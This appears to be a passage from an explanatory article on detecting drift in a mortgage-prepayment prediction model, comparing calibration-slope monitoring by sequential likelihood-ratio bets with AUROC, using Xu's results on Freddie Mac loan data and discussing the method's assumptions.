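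For the model frozen in 2015, the redrawn AUROCs varied 2.7 times as much as the real ones, so a constant slope of 0.759 describes that series badly. The slope may have fallen in months when the mix of loans would have raised AUROC, so that the two effects partly cancelled. The low share for the fitted slope fits this explanation. A team that saw only the 100% for this model's AUROC might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

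During a wave, the ECB statistic also changes with the number of prepayments, because its denominator shrinks as positives increase. Its monthly values therefore vary with mortgage rates even if the fall in AUROC stays the same.

### Evidence that a team can check every month

Separate monthly tests at the 5% level soon give false alarms, and testing all the data so far at each look also inflates the false-alarm rate. *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 calculations in which the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test rises to 14% after 5 looks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The rate rises more slowly than with separate windows because consecutive tests share most of their data. But Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test eventually raises a false alarm if the monitoring never ends.

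Xu shows the same problem for monthly slopes. In simulations with a constant slope and 36 monthly fits, all 36 of the usual 95% intervals contained the true slope in only 14% to 18% of runs.

The remedy is a running product of likelihood ratios, which starts at 1. Each month, the team divides the probability of the observed set of prepayments at a lower slope by its probability at the lowest acceptable slope, and multiplies the running product by the result. In the example with four loans, suppose the lowest acceptable slope is 1 and the lower slope is 0.5. The ratio is 0.46/0.64, or 0.71, if the top loan prepays, and 1.17, 1.92 and 3.17 for the second, third and bottom loans. If the loan that prepays is the bottom one in two of four months, the third in another and the second in the other, the product reaches about 22.

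If the slope is 1, the average ratio is 0.64 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 1.17 + 0.09 × 1.92 + 0.03 × 3.17, which is exactly 1 before rounding. If the slope is 1.5, the average is 0.85. The running total is therefore the gambler's money in a test by betting, where the gambler bets that the slope is too low.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews the theory behind such bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. No bet is favourable, so the average final sum cannot exceed the starting sum of 1. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would push the average above 1.

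Conditioning on the count makes this guarantee possible for the slope because it removes the intercept from every ratio. The average ratio is therefore at most 1 however the intercept changes from month to month.

The speed of such a test depends on the number of positives. In the simulation with normal scores, when AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the slope falls from 1 to 0.80. If the team bets on a slope of 0.80, the average logarithm of the total reaches ln 20 after about 107 positives, which takes 11 small windows or one large one. If the hospital tolerates any slope down to 0.90, it needs more than 400 positives, which is over three years of small windows.

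A lifetime guarantee can also make detection slower. Farran's PITMonitor uses a similar running total to test whether a model's calibration has changed. On artificial streams with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 changed ones, it gave false alarms in 3.8% of runs and detected a sudden change after 77 cases on average. ADWIN, an established detector without a lifetime guarantee, needed 27 cases and gave false alarms in 0.9% of runs. The Page-Hinkley test gave false alarms in over 99% of runs, but Farran left every competing detector at its default settings. PITMonitor would not suit the mortgage problem, since a change in the number of prepayments alters calibration and could trigger an alarm.

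### Results of the running total

Xu set the lowest acceptable slope at 0.646, the lower end of the reference estimate's 95% interval minus the tolerance of 0.10. Of the six series in the development period, only the logistic regression with splines reached 20, in May 2007. Neither of the two series in the held-out period reached 20.

The slope can fall without triggering an alarm. The model frozen in 2003 had an average slope of 0.71 over the next twelve years, below its reference value of 0.759 but within the tolerance. Like "AUROC since go-live", the running total is also slower to detect a fall that follows good months, because it shrinks during those months and must first regain what it lost.

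A restarted version avoids this by adding a new stake of 1 every month. If R is a month's ratio, the new sum is

$$D_t = (1 + D_{t-1})\,R_t$$

This sum has a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of 20, the average time before a false alarm is at least 20 months. In redraws of the 144-month series at the lowest acceptable slope, the sum crossed 20 in about half of the runs. Xu therefore also used redraws to find a higher threshold for each series, one that gives a false alarm in about 5% of runs. With these thresholds, the sum raised an alarm in March 2005 for the model frozen in 2003 and in March 2006 for the spline model. It raised none in the held-out years.

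The restarted sum was the preregistered test, but Xu made the simple product the primary test after seeing results on the mortgage data. This does not affect the mathematical guarantee, but it means the choice of test depended on the data.

The number of events still matters for the level of the predictions, which Xu monitors with a separate sum that tolerates an intercept between −0.10 and 0.10. This sum crossed its threshold on all eight series, often in the first month of monitoring. For the retrained model, it was above the threshold in 69 of the 116 held-out months. With the alarm on this often, a team can learn little from it except that the level needs regular adjustment.

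### The restart rule

The tests so far check for a slope below a fixed boundary. To detect any change in the slope, Xu uses the rule from *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023).

The rule uses confidence sequences. The team runs a separate bet against each possible slope and keeps the slopes whose totals are below 20. These slopes form a range that narrows as data accumulate. If the true slope is constant, there is at least a 95% probability that it never leaves the range.

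The team starts a new sequence every month and keeps the old ones running. As long as nothing changes, all the ranges should contain the true slope. When no slope lies in all of them, the team raises an alarm. In August 2019, the range based on that month alone had a lower limit of 0.932, above the upper limit of 0.916 for the sequence started in April 2017, so the alarm was for a rise.

The rule is guaranteed to run for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm. Each month adds a new bet with a stake of 1, so after t months the bets against the true slope are worth t in total on average. A false alarm requires at least one of them to be worth 20, which on average cannot happen before month 20. Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a version that makes each new sequence stricter than the last. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but takes longer to detect a change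 the longer the model has been stable.

The table lists the alarms. The last column gives the share of simulated runs that had an alarm when Xu redrew the same months with the slope held constant at 0.759.

| Model | Monitoring began | Alarm | Direction | Constant-slope runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | January 2004 | January 2005 | up | 6.2% |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | March 2005 | down | 6.5% |
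| Logistic with splines | January 2004 | March 2006 | down | 6.7% |
| Frozen in 2009 | January 2010 | August 2011 | down | 2.0% |
| Frozen in 2015 | January 2016 | April 2018 | down | 1.6% |
| Retrained | January 2016 | August 2019 | up | 4.1% |

The guarantee allows a false alarm every 20 months on average, which would be poor protection over twelve years, but the last column shows that the real false alarm rate is much lower. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of these alarms. The slope also fell for every frozen model with an alarm, as one would expect when borrowers change and the model does not.

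An alarm shows that the slope changed, but the new slope may still be acceptable. The model frozen in 2015 had an average slope of 0.760 over the whole held-out period, almost exactly the reference value. For the August 2019 alarm, even the direction of the change is doubtful. The cumulative slope estimates averaged 0.954 before that month and 0.927 from then on, so the apparent rise may have been one unusual month. Mortgage rates were falling at the time, which may have led the most eager borrowers to refinance first.

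The January 2005 alarm coincided with the model's first retraining since monitoring began. Retraining can change the scale of the scores, which moves the slope even if the borrowers have not changed.

### Specific but slow

Xu also compared the restarted slope sum with other monitors on artificial books of 4,000 loans. Xu first calibrated each monitor to give false alarms in about 5% of 144-month runs at the slope of 0.646. In one scenario, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. In another, only the intercept rose, and in a third, only the spread of the scores shrank.

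| Monitor | Detected the fall in slope | Median delay (months) | Alarms when only the intercept rose | Alarms when only the spread shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted slope sum | 99% | 45 | 0% | 0% |
| CUSUM chart of scores | 100% | 16 | 81% | 74% |
| AUROC control chart | 4% | 79 | 5–7% | 17% |

The slope sum gave no false alarms in the scenarios where the relationship between scores and outcomes was intact, but it took almost four years to detect the fall. The preregistered aim was a delay of at most half that of the best competitor, and the actual delay was almost three times as long. The AUROC chart did worst because its limits had to allow for noise, and it still gave false alarms when the loans became more alike.

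The delay is shorter for larger books. With a true slope of 0.90, the median time until the whole confidence range lay below 1 was 26 months for books of 2,000 loans, 13 for 5,000, 4 for 20,000 and 2 for 50,000.

### The slope is not the AUROC

Doubling every predicted log-odds doesn't change the ranking of the loans, so AUROC stays the same. But the slope halves, because the true log-odds rise half as much for each unit of the score. In Xu's test, doubling the log-odds in month 19 triggered the restart rule that same month. A frozen model keeps its scale, but a team that retrains its model should restart the monitor or rescale the new scores first.

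AUROC can also fall while the slope stays constant and the model is as good as before, because the loans have become more alike. Suppose the next month's four loans score 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and the slope is still 1. The probability that the highest-scoring loan is the one that prepays is then 0.46, as in the earlier example with a slope of 0.5, and the average AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.69.

The slope does not respond to such a change, which is an advantage for a team that wants to know whether the model needs repair. A team that uses the ranking to make decisions still needs AUROC, because its decisions get worse when the loans are more alike. Xu had expected the AUROC implied by the predicted risks (model-based concordance) to explain at least 70% of the variation in the real AUROC, but it explained between 7% and 45%.

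AUROC also depends slightly on the intercept. In a calculation with 200,000 loans and a slope of 1, moving the intercept from −1.22 to 0.51 changed the best attainable AUROC by only 0.0034, because prepayments are rare in any month.

### Assumptions and missing evidence

The method assumes a straight-line relationship between the predicted and the true log-odds. Tests for a curve rejected the straight line at the 5% level in 16 of the retrained model's 144 development months and 19 of its 116 held-out months. Chance alone would produce about 7 and 6 rejections. For the model frozen in 2003, the tests rejected it in 47 of 144 months. If the relationship is curved, the fitted slope changes whenever the loans move to a different part of the curve. In simulations with a curve somewhat stronger than in the mortgage data, a shift in the scores did not raise the restarted slope sum's false-alarm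 rate. With a curve three times as strong, the rate rose from 4% to 8%.

Outcomes within a month must also be independent once the intercept has accounted for anything that affects all loans equally. The intercept can account for a fall in mortgage rates that multiplies every loan's odds by the same factor, but not for a lender's refinancing campaign in one state, which makes a group of loans prepay together. When Xu simulated shocks to groups of loans, the slope sum's false-alarm rate stayed between 3.6% and 6.4%, so moderate dependence had little effect on it.

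A single slope can also hide differences between groups of loans. For the model frozen in 2003, the slope was 0.73 for the newest loans and 1.20 for the oldest, so no single correction would suit both. Liberty Street Economics found that during the pandemic boom, borrowers refinanced nearly a third of the mortgages from 2015 or later, but under 9% of those from before 2010. A refinancing wave can therefore change the mix of ages among the remaining loans, which changes the overall slope.

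All the real-world evidence comes from one panel. Freddie Mac's standard dataset contains only fixed-rate loans and excludes those from government programmes, such as mortgages for veterans. Liberty Street Economics reports that borrowers refinanced 38% of veterans' mortgages during the boom, compared with 25% of those backed by Freddie Mac and its sister company Fannie Mae. The slope may behave differently in a portfolio of veterans' mortgages, or in one with 10 positives a month instead of 300.

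It is also unclear how much a slope alarm matters to a lender. After accounting for the error in the overall level, Xu found that evidence of a changed slope explained at most another 2% of the variation in forecast errors for the loans most likely to prepay. Xu had expected forecasts for these loans to be clearly worse in months with strong evidence of a changed slope. Xu did not calculate the effect on cash flows, which would show what a missed change in the slope costs.
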